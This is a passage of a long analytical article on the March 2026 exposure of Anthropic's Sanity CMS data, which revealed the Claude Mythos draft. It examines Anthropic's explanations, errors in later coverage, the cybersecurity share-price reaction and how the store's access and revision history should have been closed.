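The spokesperson also blamed "human error in the CMS configuration", which puts the fault with Anthropic's staff rather than its supplier. The cybersecurity professionals who spoke to Fortune came to the same conclusion, though from outside they could see just the result of the settings. Only Anthropic can say who chose those settings, or whether anyone consciously chose them.

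The third claim was that the problem was "unrelated to Claude, Cowork, or any Anthropic AI tools". (Cowork is Anthropic's AI agent for office tasks.) Nolan explains that this mattered because several technology companies had recently had trouble with AI-generated code or AI agents, and Anthropic had boasted of automating much of its own software development. It would have been much more embarrassing for Anthropic if Claude had misconfigured the website.

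This claim rests almost entirely on Anthropic's word. Public access is Sanity's default, which explains why the store was open without any AI tool being involved. The Mythos draft is harder to judge, because somebody probably created the document in code, and a programmer at Anthropic may well have used Claude to help. There is no evidence that this happened, but an outsider can't rule it out, and the spokesperson did not describe how the company had ruled it out.

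According to the fourth claim, the exposed materials were "early drafts of content considered for publication". The description fits the Mythos post in one respect, since Anthropic may still have been choosing between two names for the model. The word "early" is more doubtful, because the post already had a publication date and Anthropic officially announced the model less than four weeks after the last edit to the draft.

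The description fits other files badly. The leftover banners and logos were not early drafts, and Anthropic is unlikely to have considered publishing the image about parental leave. The PDF about the retreat was presumably for the guests. Nolan writes that the company "sought to downplay the significance" of some of the material, which seems right.

Finally, the spokesperson said the materials did not involve "core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data, or security architecture". Nothing in Fortune's articles contradicts this. The files Nolan describes are the kind a company keeps for its website, and reading them gave nobody access to Claude or to customers' conversations. The Mythos draft described an AI system, so the statement is true only in the sense that the system itself was not exposed.

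However, nobody outside Anthropic has published a list of the files, so the public cannot check that all of them were harmless in this way. Pauwels and Paz were better placed to notice customer records or passwords, and Nolan does not report that either of them found any. The spokesperson's list also leaves out employee information such as parental leave, which is personal even though it is not customer data.

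Anthropic was more forthcoming about what the files had revealed. It confirmed the new model and said it was "being deliberate" about the release because of the model's abilities. It also confirmed the retreat, which it described as one of a series of events it had held over the past year.

Anthropic does not appear to have published its own account of the exposure. VPNCentral's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos leak reveals a stronger AI model* noted that the company had not released a full timeline, the total scope of the exposed files, or whether anyone other than journalists had accessed the store. The company's known explanation consists of a few sentences in Fortune. Other publications have repeated them, so their articles quoting "human error" are not independent sources for that explanation.

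### Errors in later coverage

Because Anthropic said so little, writers who wanted a fuller story had to build on Fortune's articles, and some added details that Fortune had not reported.

The worst example is AI Tool Briefing's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Leak*, which wrongly describes nearly 3,000 website files as roughly 3,000 internal documents about the model, including safety evaluations and development plans. Fortune quoted only one document about Mythos, the draft blog post.

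AI Tool Briefing also quotes an "internal memo" in which Anthropic's researchers supposedly wrote that the model "crosses thresholds previously considered theoretical". Neither of Fortune's articles mentions such a memo or supports the claim that search engines had indexed the documents. Nolan's phrase "publicly searchable" means only that people could search the store itself, and a store can be open to anyone who sends it a suitable request without appearing in search results.

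The article's chronology is also wrong. Its author describes waking on Thursday morning to 47 notifications about the leak, but Fortune did not publish the story until Thursday night. The author also says that shares in the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike had fallen 7% by the time the author had read the first dozen notifications, but according to solomonneas.dev's *Claude Mythos*, cybersecurity shares fell on Friday. The sources listed at the end of AI Tool Briefing's article include Reuters and The Information but not Fortune.

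Nolan uses the phrase "unprecedented cybersecurity risks" in her own summary of what the draft says Anthropic believed, but it does not appear in any of the seven passages she quotes. Gizmodo's headline, *Leaked Anthropic Model Presents ‘Unprecedented Cybersecurity Risks,’ Much to Pentagon’s Pleasure*, puts the same words in quotation marks, which is defensible if Gizmodo was quoting Fortune. But within two days, AI Tool Briefing had misattributed Nolan's wording to Anthropic's "own internal safety researchers".

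Anthropic's spokesperson used the phrase "step change" in reply to Fortune's questions after the leak, but AI Tool Briefing presents it as the company's internal description of the model. The difference matters because AI Tool Briefing goes on to argue that internal memos are always more honest than press releases, and this phrase came from a press statement.

People on social media shared figures that Fortune had not reported. The most popular claim was that Mythos had 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training and a rough measure of its size. According to solomonneas.dev, this figure is not in Fortune's reporting or Anthropic's official statements. The site quotes another writer, Stephen Fitzpatrick, who had seen it circulating within hours alongside a claimed training cost of $10 billion. Readers could not easily tell which claims came from Fortune.

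In the passage that Fortune quoted, Anthropic claimed "dramatically higher scores" than Opus 4.6 on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity, but gave no numbers. Any exact score that circulated in March must have come from another source.

Even careful accounts got some details wrong. The solomonneas.dev post, one of the better attempts to separate fact from rumour, credits both Fortune articles to Jeremy Kahn in its footnotes, but Nolan wrote them. MediaPost's *Anthropic's Legal Wins, IPO, Next-Gen 'Mythos' Leap* calls Pauwels a "Fortune cybersecurity researcher", although Pauwels does not work for the magazine. It also says a spokesperson acknowledged the name Claude Mythos and said that training was complete, but both details came from the draft.

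### The suspicion that Anthropic staged the leak

Some readers doubted that the exposure was an accident. On the forum Hacker News, one commenter under a link posted by Aedelon (2026), *Anthropic's Mythos leak*, asked how anyone could know that this was "not just gaming the market before the IPO" (initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public).

The timing does look convenient. Gizmodo noted that The Information had reported at about the same time that Anthropic was considering an IPO later in the year, and that the company would want investors to know about a secret, very powerful model. The draft was also flattering because it emphasised how dangerous the model was. AI companies often do this, and it has the side effect of making their models sound impressive. News that seems to have leaked by accident can also be more persuasive than an advertisement.

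Later events partly fit this suspicion. In *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, published in April, Nolan (2026) put the company's value at around $380 billion and wrote that withholding the model could pay off in the long run. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted draft IPO paperwork to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

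But the IPO was still a long way off in March. Anthropic's public *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October and leaves the share price blank. By then, investors had known about Mythos for more than six months from Anthropic's own announcement. The leak, whatever excitement it created, came only 12 days before that announcement.

The newsletter Natural 20 made a different argument, based on timing, claiming that the leak came days before the retreat for chief executives where Anthropic was going to show Mythos for the first time, and that the draft was polished enough to be the final version. Fortune's report gives this limited support. Nolan calls the retreat "upcoming" without giving a date, and writes that guests would experience unreleased Claude capabilities, which might not have meant Mythos. One would also expect to find a polished draft in a CMS shortly before a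 launch.

The other files make it unlikely that Anthropic opened the store for publicity. A company that wanted to publicise a model had no reason to expose an image about an employee's parental leave, or a document about a private event for the customers it was trying to win. The files are weaker evidence against the Mythos draft being leaked on purpose, because somebody at Anthropic who already knew that the store was open could have added the draft and ignored everything else.

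The method would also have been strange. Anyone using it would have faced a long wait for a stranger to find a post with no page, unless they also tipped someone off. An anonymous email to a journalist would have been quicker and would not have made the company look careless.

The leak made Anthropic look careless at a bad time. The company was in court against the US Department of Defense, which had labelled it a security risk after it refused to allow its models to be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A judge temporarily blocked the label on the same Thursday that Fortune published. Gizmodo reported that Emil Michael, a senior official at the department and a frequent critic of Anthropic, responded to the leak by asking, "Is it not clear yet that we have a problem here?" It is difficult to see why Anthropic would have chosen to invite such criticism that day, though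 it did not control when Fortune published.

The repair also suggests that Anthropic was caught by surprise. The company apparently deleted the draft and closed the store to searches, but missed the old versions that Sanity keeps. The developer at iter.ca emailed Anthropic about this second gap at 10 pm, received a reply nine minutes later and found the gap closed the next morning. Someone who had planned the leak would probably have learned beforehand how the store worked. The speed of the repair is weaker evidence of an accident, because a company faking one would also hurry to clean up.

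Five days after its first articles, Fortune reported that Anthropic had also leaked around 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code. The second leak exposed a popular product's code to competitors and contained no flattering announcement. This makes it more plausible that the first leak was also due to carelessness, though it does not prove it.

An accident is therefore much more likely than a staged leak. Gizmodo was sarcastic about the publicity, but it also saw "little reason to believe" that Anthropic had left the material out for someone to find. An ordinary default setting and one post published too early are enough to explain what happened. To stage a leak, someone would have had to accept considerable embarrassment for a small head start on an announcement that was coming anyway.

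Nobody outside Anthropic can prove whether the exposure was deliberate, because the same settings would have exposed the draft either way. An employee may also have tipped off a researcher or journalist without the company's knowledge. Anthropic may have records of who put the draft there and who last changed the dataset's visibility, but those records would not show what anyone intended.

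## What the exposed files said, and how the claims held up

The Mythos draft was a launch announcement for a model that Anthropic had finished training but did not yet want to sell to everyone. The company published its official announcement on 7 April. Most of the draft's claims reappeared in April with more evidence, although Anthropic dropped one of the model's two names.

### The Mythos draft

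Nolan inferred that the post was part of a planned product launch because it was laid out as a web page and had a publication date. She did not report the date. In her article on the security lapse, she mentions "upcoming product announcements", but the model is the only product she describes.

In the draft, Anthropic called the model "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed". Anthropic wrote that it belonged to a new tier, larger and more intelligent than Opus, and had scored "dramatically higher" than Opus 4.6 on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. Anthropic said the model was expensive to run and not ready for general release.

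Four of the seven passages Nolan quoted are about cyberattacks. Anthropic claimed the model was "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", and expected a wave of models that could exploit vulnerabilities faster than defenders could respond. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, for instance, to crash or take control of a computer. A model that finds such flaws helps both sides, but defenders have more work because they must write a fix and install it on every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one machine that still has the flaw.

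Anthropic therefore planned to start with a small group of organisations, which could use the model to strengthen their software before attackers had anything similar. It also wanted to study the model's near-term cybersecurity risks and share the results with defenders.

### Mythos and Capybara

It is unclear how the draft's two names, Mythos and Capybara, relate. Anthropic wrote that "Capybara" was the name of the new tier, so Mythos could be the first model in that tier, just as Opus 4.6 is a model in the Opus tier. VPNCentral's *Cybersecurity stocks slide after report says Anthropic is testing a more powerful AI model* describes them this way. But Anthropic also wrote of releasing "Claude Capybara", which supports Nolan's view that both names refer to one model.

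Two versions circulated online, one for each name. If both are genuine, Anthropic was probably choosing between two names for the same thing. However, it is not certain that both came from Anthropic's store. Nolan mentions one draft post, and the developer at iter.ca retrieved only the document called `featureMythos`.

By April, Anthropic had settled on the name Mythos, which it said was Ancient Greek for "utterance" or "narrative". It used the name for the model and also referred to "Mythos-class models". An October update to the same web page lists Claude Mythos 5.1 alongside Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, so Mythos has taken the place the draft gave to Capybara.

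### The retreat and the leftover files

The PDF about the retreat described a two-day "intimate gathering" in the English countryside, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was due to attend. It identified the guests only as Europe's most influential business leaders. They would hear from lawmakers and policymakers about how businesses were adopting AI, and try Claude capabilities that Anthropic had not yet released. Nolan presented the event as part of the company's effort to sell its models to large corporate customers.

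The PDF was mildly embarrassing as a marketing document, but it could have been a bigger problem for the guests' security, because anyone who opened it before the event could presumably learn where a group of prominent executives would be staying.

The exposed files included the leftover images, banners and logos, the picture whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave, and apparently audio recordings. Nolan does not describe what was on the recordings.

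### The draft and the April announcement

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, its programme for giving the model to organisations that maintain important software. The table compares the draft, as Fortune reported it, with Anthropic's announcement.

| | Mythos draft, March | Official announcement, 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Claude Mythos, also called Capybara | Claude Mythos Preview, with no mention of Capybara |
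| Tier | A new tier above Opus, larger, more capable and more expensive | A "Mythos-class" model, with Opus 4.6 as Anthropic's next-best; no statement about its size |
| Cyber claims | Far ahead of any other AI model; a wave of similar models will outpace defenders | Better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws; such abilities will soon spread |
| Who got access | A small group of early-access users, with a focus on organisations securing their software | 11 named partners and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software |
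| General release | Not yet ready | No plan to release this model generally; similar models to follow once better safeguards exist |

Anthropic was less explicit about the tier in April than in the draft, but *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), published the same day by Anthropic's partner Amazon Web Services, calls the model a "fundamentally new model class". Anthropic set the price at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Partners would pay this only after using free credits of up to $100 million.

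The release plan had become much more specific. Fortune's extracts from the draft mention early access for organisations but not Project Glasswing, its partners or its budget. The partners included Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks by 7 April, so some were probably testing it when Fortune reported the leak.

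Anthropic's position on general release also became firmer. In March it described the model as not yet ready for the public, and in April it said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It intended to try new safeguards first on an Opus model, where a mistake would be less dangerous. On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released a version with safeguards, Claude Fable 5. The release was consistent with the April statement, which applied only to Mythos Preview. According to the unofficial site mythos.one, Fable 5 passes high-risk queries to Claude Opus 4.8.

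### Test scores and software flaws

DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* lists April test results that support the draft's claim of much higher scores. On CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, so the new model failed about half as often as the old one.

In the draft's other two areas, the model scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and 97.6% on the 2026 US mathematics olympiad. DataNorth describes both results as double-digit improvements over Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

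The vulnerabilities Mythos Preview found in real software are more striking than its test scores. Within a few weeks, it had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the problem.

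The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take complete control of a computer. Maintainers had fixed all three of these problems before Anthropic described them. For many others, Anthropic published only a hash of the details. The hash doesn't help attackers, and once the details are released, anyone can use it to confirm that the company already had them in April.

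In its April announcement, Anthropic did not repeat the draft's claim that the model was far ahead of every other AI model in cybersecurity. It instead compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 and human experts, and claimed the highest scores of any model only for coding. The draft's claim may still have been true, but the announcement is not direct evidence for it.

The prediction that other models would follow has held up among Anthropic's own models. In October, the company expanded a programme that gives vetted security professionals access to advanced cyber capabilities with fewer automatic blocks. The programme covers Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as well as Mythos 5.1, which suggests that by then Anthropic considered even its mid-sized model capable enough to need those blocks.

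Anthropic was also giving similar warnings in private. *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026), an article on the April announcement, cites an Axios report that the company had told senior US officials Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks significantly more likely that year. This makes it harder to dismiss the draft's warnings as advertising.

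### Cybersecurity shares on 27 March

Fortune published its articles late on a Thursday evening, so Friday 27 March was the first US trading day after they appeared. Cybersecurity shares fell almost at once. By 15:15 GMT, less than two hours after trading began, CrowdStrike was down 5.4%, Palo Alto Networks 5.5% and Zscaler 5.6%, according to ShareCompare (2026). At their lowest points that day, the three were down between 7.8% and 9.5%, according to Bloomberg figures that Maliarenko and Saifutdinova cited on the financial site Oninvest.

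Prices then recovered slightly. According to Bloomberg closing figures relayed by VPNCentral, the Global X Cybersecurity ETF still lost 4.5% and closed at its lowest level since November 2023. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler each lost more than 5%, and Cloudflare lost 3.4%.

Other reports give different numbers. Inshorts' *Cybersecurity stocks fall up to 6% on Claude Mythos poses major risks report* lists falls of about 6% for the three large companies and attributes the 4.5% figure to a different fund, run by iShares. In her April article, Nolan gives a range of 5% to 11% for seven companies but doesn't specify the period. Some of the differences are probably because the outlets checked prices at different times of day.

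### How much of the fall the leak explains

US shares fell broadly that day. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the S&P 500 and the Dow Jones Industrial Average each fell 1.7% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq composite fell 2.1%. The market had its fifth losing week in a row, and its worst since the Iran war began. Oil prices were rising, and investors feared that a long conflict would cause global inflation.

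The cybersecurity fund fell 2.4 percentage points more than the Nasdaq. The leak may account for less than that, because shares in fast-growing software companies tend to move further than the market as a whole. If, for illustration, the fund normally moved one and a half times as far as the Nasdaq, it would have lost about 3.2% that day without any news from Anthropic, and only 1.3 points would be unexplained.

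There are still good reasons to think Fortune's report had some effect. The shares fell at the first opportunity after publication, and by more than the market. Tenable was down 8.3% in the morning, more than the larger companies. Its products look for vulnerabilities in customers' systems, so it had particular reason to worry about an AI model that finds them.

Investors had reacted this way to Anthropic before. In February, the company launched Claude Code Security, which SecurityWeek's *Claude's New AI Vulnerability Scanner Sends Cybersecurity Shares Plunging* describes as a tool that scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes. The same Global X fund fell 4.9% that day, according to the Israeli technology site CTech. CrowdStrike fell 8%, Okta 9.2%, and JFrog, which sells tools for software developers, nearly 25%.

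Anthropic had announced that product itself, which shows that investors could be frightened without a leak. In March, investors were probably reacting to the existence of a powerful new model, which Anthropic was going to announce anyway. Because of the leak, they learned about it earlier, and from extracts of a draft full of warnings, without the list of partners that Anthropic published in April.

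That list seems to have lifted share prices at first. CrowdStrike gained 6.2% and Palo Alto Networks nearly 5% after Anthropic named them as partners, according to Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk*. But CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* reported that CrowdStrike lost 7.5% and Zscaler 11.4% on Thursday 9 April. A careful launch with no leak might therefore have caused a similar fall, only later.

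The leak cannot account for the sector's losses over the whole year. The Global X fund closed on 27 March down more than 21% since the start of 2026. It fell 4.5% that day, so it was already down roughly 17% before anyone could trade on the Mythos news.

### Analysts who thought investors were wrong

Several analysts thought that the market had misread the story. The investment bank Stephens argued that the model's "cyber capabilities" meant that attackers might misuse it, not that it could replace security products. *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (Kumaresan, 2026), published that morning, quotes the bank's description of AI as a "cyber threat accelerant". Todd Weller, an analyst at Stephens, called the fall a buying opportunity because more attacks would mean more demand for protection.

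Berenberg, another bank, reached a similar conclusion from nearly the opposite premise. It expected "incremental advances" and pointed out that Claude could already help developers write more secure code, so the functions under discussion were "not new in principle". In hindsight this underestimated the model, and the argument from Stephens, which took the danger seriously, has held up better.

Peter Weed of the research firm Bernstein thought Anthropic would also try to stop hackers from using its product, which he considered a minimum standard for such a model. A portfolio manager at Equity Armor Investments asked why the best security companies would not be the ones to fight a new threat. The manager had a financial interest in that view, since the manager's funds owned shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet. Palo Alto Networks chief executive Nikesh Arora bought about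 $10 million of the company's shares as share prices fell. He also had an interest in restoring confidence, but he was risking his own money.

By November, share prices had moved in the analysts' favour. *When AI Speaks, Do Cyber Stocks Listen?* (Privette, 2026) tracked 13 cybersecurity companies from the beginning of January. The group was down 19.8% at the end of March, and in April it reached a low of 25.6% below its starting point. By 2 November it was up 64.4%, while the S&P 500 had gained 10%.

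Privette's explanation is that finding a flaw is now arguably the easiest part of the job, and companies still need help approving, installing and checking fixes. AI developers had also increased demand by drawing attention to how many vulnerabilities their models could find. This is consistent with a Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg, *CrowdStrike shares fall as ‘Mythos moment’ fails to cheer investors* (2026), that the Mythos announcement had lifted demand for security software. CrowdStrike's shares still fell 7% that day in June because its forecasts did not meet investors' high expectations.

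Two large companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, contributed 47.4 percentage points of the group's gain, and both were Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, so the recovery does not prove that every security company was safe from AI. Privette also warns that marking the dates of AI announcements on a price chart does not show that they caused the price changes, which applies to the fall on 27 March as much as to the later rise.

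## How access was closed, and why the first fix was incomplete

Anthropic closed public access to the store in two stages. On Thursday 26 March, after Fortune told the company about the problem, Anthropic removed the Mythos draft and, according to Fortune, blocked public access. However, outsiders could still read old versions of Anthropic's posts, including the draft, without logging in until the company turned off all unauthenticated access overnight.

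### Two accounts of the first fix

In her article on the security lapse, Nolan writes that Anthropic "took steps to secure the data" so that the public could no longer access it. In her article on the model, she specifies that the company removed the public's ability to search the store and retrieve documents from it. She also writes there that the draft was available "prior to Thursday evening", so Anthropic probably acted only a few hours before Fortune published.

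The developer at iter.ca found that the store was still partly open. Requests without a login returned the text of Anthropic's live website. A request for the Mythos draft by its identifier failed because the draft had been removed. But Sanity also accepts requests for a document as it stood at a given time or revision, and the developer used such a request to read the draft. Requesting it by time takes no inside knowledge, because any moment between the draft's creation on 13 March and its removal should work.

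The accounts therefore conflict on whether strangers could still retrieve documents that night. Sanity's documentation supports the developer's account. According to the January 2026 text of Sanity's *History*, anyone requesting old versions from a private dataset had to log in. The developer got the text without logging in, so the dataset must still have been public then.

Nolan may have been describing how the fix looked from outside. If Anthropic had deleted the Mythos draft and the other sensitive records, repeating the searches that found them would have returned no results. She gives no source for either statement, so she may also have been relaying what Anthropic told her.

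Alternatively, Anthropic may have made the dataset private on Thursday and then had to reopen it when pages stopped loading, because its own web server was reading the store without a token. Both accounts would then be accurate, but for different hours. Neither mentions an outage, so this is less likely than a fix that only removed particular items.

A leftover copy in a cache (a temporary store of earlier responses) is an even weaker explanation. The developer did send queries to Sanity's cached address, but according to Sanity's *API CDN*, the cache matches responses to the exact web address of a request. It could therefore only have returned a response to a query that somebody had already sent in the same words. It also doesn't handle requests for old versions.

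The developer emailed Anthropic at 10 pm and received a reply nine minutes later, but does not give a time zone. Pacific time fits better than US Eastern, because the developer had already seen the leak and traced it to Sanity, and 10 pm Pacific was more than two and a half hours after Fortune's first article. If the time was Eastern, the email came 25 minutes before the article, and the developer must have seen the leaked post somewhere else first. By the time the developer woke up, Anthropic had disabled all unauthenticated access.

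### Why deleting the draft did not withdraw it

Sanity's editing interface shows colleagues each other's changes as they type. To do this, it sends each edit to the store as a patch, a small record of what changed. According to Sanity's *History experience*, the store keeps these patches, which together make up a document's revision history.

Editors also need old versions to undo mistakes, such as ruining a paragraph or deleting the wrong page. Sanity's *Introducing History API & Experience* describes an interface for browsing and restoring earlier versions.

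An ordinary deletion must keep this history so that it can be reversed. The store stops returning the document in searches but keeps its earlier versions until a retention period ends. The period is 3 days on Sanity's Free plan, 90 days on Growth and 365 days on Enterprise, where customers can negotiate a different limit. Every day, Sanity merges revisions older than the cutoff into one and permanently deletes the older records. Sanity introduced the limits so that customers could comply with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

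If Anthropic deleted the draft on 26 March and did nothing else, someone with access could have recovered it until about 29 March on the Free plan, 24 June on Growth, or late March 2027 on Enterprise. On any of these plans, the draft would still have been recoverable on the night of the leak.

Anthropic was probably on Sanity's Enterprise plan. Sanity's price list, *Plans that scale with you*, names Anthropic as a customer, which also supports the developer's identification of the product. The list includes the "History API", the service that returned the old version of the draft, only under Enterprise. But the list is newer than the leak, and Sanity's *Find and restore deleted documents* gives retention limits for the History API on all three plans.

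That guide explains how a customer can recover a deleted document without knowing its identifier. The customer requests a list of recent changes, finds the deletion, and then requests the document as it was just before that. The guide's instructions are to use a token for both requests, but in March the developer retrieved the draft's text without one.

Other databases make the same distinction between deleting and erasing. In one Apache database, deleting a record only marks it as deleted and creates a new revision. A separate "purge" command erases the record, and Apache intends it for cases such as a credit card number stored by mistake.

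### The rule about current access

Sanity's documentation warns that anyone who can access a document today can also access all its previous revisions. Strangers can therefore read every published version of a live post in a public dataset, including errors the company has since corrected. The developer quotes this rule to explain why the Mythos draft was still readable.

However, the rule does not quite explain why the old versions were still available. Anthropic had removed the draft, so nobody outside the company could access it "today". Taken literally, the rule should have made the old versions unavailable too.

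When a stranger requests a deleted document, Sanity may check only whether strangers can read documents with that kind of identifier. According to Sanity's older access guide, they can read everything at the top level of a public dataset, and `featureMythos` was a top-level identifier whether or not the document still existed. This is an inference, because the documentation does not explain how the rule applies to deleted documents. If it is correct, a published document deleted from a public dataset remained readable to anyone who knew its identifier until the retention period ended.

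Anthropic may have unpublished the post instead of deleting it. The two would have looked much the same to an outsider, and the old published versions would have remained in the history either way.

Sanity's later *History API reference* adds a stricter rule, "All requests must be authenticated". It also keeps the older line requiring a login for private datasets, which the new rule makes redundant. Another copy of Sanity's *History* uses the newer page layout but lacks the new rule, so Sanity did not add the rule simply as part of the redesign.

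The developer read the draft without a login in March, so if the new line is accurate, the software has changed since then. Sanity doesn't say when or why it changed. The change came after the leak, but that alone isn't evidence that the leak caused it.

### What a complete repair involves

Deleting one document is a small part of closing access. The table lists the steps for a company in Anthropic's position and what outsiders know about Anthropic's own repair.

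| Step | What it stops | What it does not stop | Did Anthropic do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the document | Strangers finding the current text | Requests for old versions | Apparently, on 26 March |
| Make the dataset private | Strangers reading any text or old version, or listing files | Opening a file at a known address | Yes, or something equivalent, by the morning of 27 March |
| Have the website's server use a token | Nothing, but it keeps the site working with a private dataset | Misuse of the token if it leaks | Probably, if the server was not already using one |
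| Purge the history | Recovery of the old text, even by staff | Reading of copies made earlier | Unknown |
| Remove the files | Delivery of the originals from the store | Delivery of cached copies | Unknown |
| Clear the caches or wait for them to expire | Delivery of cached copies | Use of files people have downloaded | Unknown |
| Read the access logs | Nothing, but they show what outsiders requested | Any of the above | Unknown |

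Making the dataset private is the most important step because it closes public access to the current text, the old versions and the list of files at once. It also best matches the developer's description of the second fix. If the website had been reading the store without a token, Anthropic had to give its server one before making the dataset private.

The server must then keep the token secret and pass on only what the public should see. If a programmer puts the token in code that runs in readers' browsers, anyone can copy it. Sanity warns that this would in effect make the whole dataset public again.

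### Purging the history

A purge immediately removes all of a document's revisions. Sanity has offered it since March 2023, according to Sanity's *Transactions*, so it was available to Anthropic in principle.

Purging is hard to do quickly, though. According to Sanity's *Document mutation patterns*, it requires a permission called `editHistory`, which none of the standard roles include, so even an administrator who tries it gets an error. The customer must first create a custom role, which only the Enterprise plan allows, and must do so in code because the web console does not offer this permission.

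Making a dataset private is enough to keep strangers out, but a purge also protects the text if someone later steals a token or accidentally makes the dataset public again. A purge erases the company's own record of who changed what, so the company should first save a copy for its investigation.

The purge also leaves the document's identifier behind. According to Sanity's *Data retention policy*, the company keeps customer-chosen identifiers until the customer deletes the entire dataset, and strongly recommends never putting sensitive information in them. Someone had given the draft the identifier `featureMythos`, which contains the unannounced model's name.

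### Files and cached copies

Anthropic's second fix stopped strangers from listing the exposed images and PDFs. If the files were in an ordinary dataset, anyone who had kept a file's address could still open it, so the company also had to remove each sensitive file separately.

Replacing a file leaves the original online, because the corrected PDF gets a new address and the old one still leads to the original. Deleting the original is better, but according to Sanity's *Asset CDN*, this does not clear copies already cached on the delivery servers. The servers keep those copies indefinitely, and Sanity clears them only when a customer deletes a whole dataset or project.

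If the relay behind Anthropic's own image addresses kept copies, the company had to clear them separately. Otherwise, an image removed from Sanity could still open at Anthropic's address.

This can also happen on services other than Sanity. Shopify (2026), which hosts online shops, announced that from 7 April it would no longer clear cached copies when a customer deleted or replaced a file, so the copies now remain available until they expire. The change reduces the work for Shopify's delivery network, and an old product photo is harmless for most shops, but an accidental upload is now harder to take back.

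Cached text is less of a problem than cached files. Sanity's outermost cache is short-lived and does not hold private datasets, and its inner cache stores responses separately for each token. If the main store is unavailable, the inner cache can return its last responses for up to two hours. A careful administrator would therefore test the store right after closing it and again a few hours later.

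### What access logs could show

An investigator can use request logs to see how far the exposed material spread. Each line in Sanity's logs includes the time of a request, the full web address, the sender's IP address and the size of the response, according to Sanity's *Request logs data reference*. The investigator could look for requests that the company's own server would not send, such as one for every document in the store or one for an old version of `featureMythos`.

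The logs have gaps. Some programs send the query in the body of a request, so it does not appear in the logged URL. An IP address identifies a connection, not a person. Anyone who opened an image through Anthropic's own relay would probably appear in Sanity's logs under the relay's IP address, so Anthropic would need the relay's logs too.

The investigator also has to act quickly. Sanity's *Request logs* describes a download, available on every plan, that covers at most the seven days before the day it is requested. If Anthropic had downloaded the logs on 27 March, it would have received requests from 20 to 26 March but missed the draft's first week in the store. By 3 April, the download would no longer have included the day of the leak. The file is also limited to one gigabyte, which may cover less than a week on a busy site.

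Some Enterprise customers can have logs delivered continuously to their own storage, but this is off by default. Sanity's policy is to delete or anonymise logs within 90 days, so the company may have been able to supply older logs if Anthropic asked in time. Anthropic has not said whether it examined any logs.

None of these steps could recall copies that people had already made. Fortune and the two researchers had read the material before the first fix, and M1Astra's copy of the Mythos draft was soon in an archive that Anthropic did not control. The repair kept new visitors out and protected files that nobody had yet taken, but it came too late to keep the Mythos draft private.

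### Making the store private from the start

A company can avoid most of this work by making its dataset private before anyone adds confidential material. If someone then forgets a setting, staff will notice a missing page, whereas they might not have noticed a leak.

The direct cost is small. Growth, the cheapest Sanity plan with private datasets, costs $15 per seat per month, so a team of ten would pay $150 a month.

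Programmers must also store the token safely on the server and filter out unfinished drafts, the step that Ash had missed. According to Sanity's *Changelog*, customers have been able to restrict a token to particular IP addresses since 27 November 2026. This makes a stolen token less useful, but someone has to update the list of addresses whenever the company moves its servers.

Files are harder to keep private by default. The Media Library is an add-on to the Enterprise plan, and according to Sanity, a user's choice to make uploads private lasts only for that session, so staff must remember to select it each time. The server must also create a signed link for every private picture the website displays.

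### A separate store for embargoed material

A company could instead leave its main dataset public and keep material about unannounced products in a second, private one. If an editor published something there too early, only colleagues would see it. The private dataset would also protect the list of files, as long as staff uploaded announcement images to it too.

The Growth plan includes two datasets. Many teams already use the second for testing, and a third costs $999 a month, far more than the ten seats cost in the earlier example. Enterprise customers negotiate the number of datasets.

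The larger burden falls on the people preparing a launch. Sanity does not let a single query combine documents from two datasets, so a preview of the new page cannot easily include author profiles or related posts from the main one. On launch day, somebody has to copy the text and pictures to the main dataset and check the links, probably in a hurry. Teams that find this too slow may start putting announcements in the public dataset again.

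The dotted identifiers that Sanity suggests for confidential documents cost only a programmer's time, but they do not hide the documents' pictures and PDFs.

### Testing the store as a stranger would

Both arrangements depend on settings that someone can later change with one command. So a company also needs a routine test that queries the store from outside, with no login or token, and warns staff if it retrieves anything that should be private.

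A private dataset is simple to test because the program can request every document and treat any result as a fault. It should also request an old version of a deleted document, which would have revealed the weakness in Anthropic's first fix. A third request can check whether a confidential file still opens at its address.

A public dataset is harder to test because the program has to compare the documents it receives with the pages on the website. Many records, such as menus and author profiles, legitimately have no page of their own. Staff must keep an up-to-date list of these exceptions, or they will get so many false alarms that they start ignoring them. Even so, if the dataset was already public when the Mythos draft was created, a daily comparison would have flagged the draft within a day, almost two weeks before Fortune contacted Anthropic.

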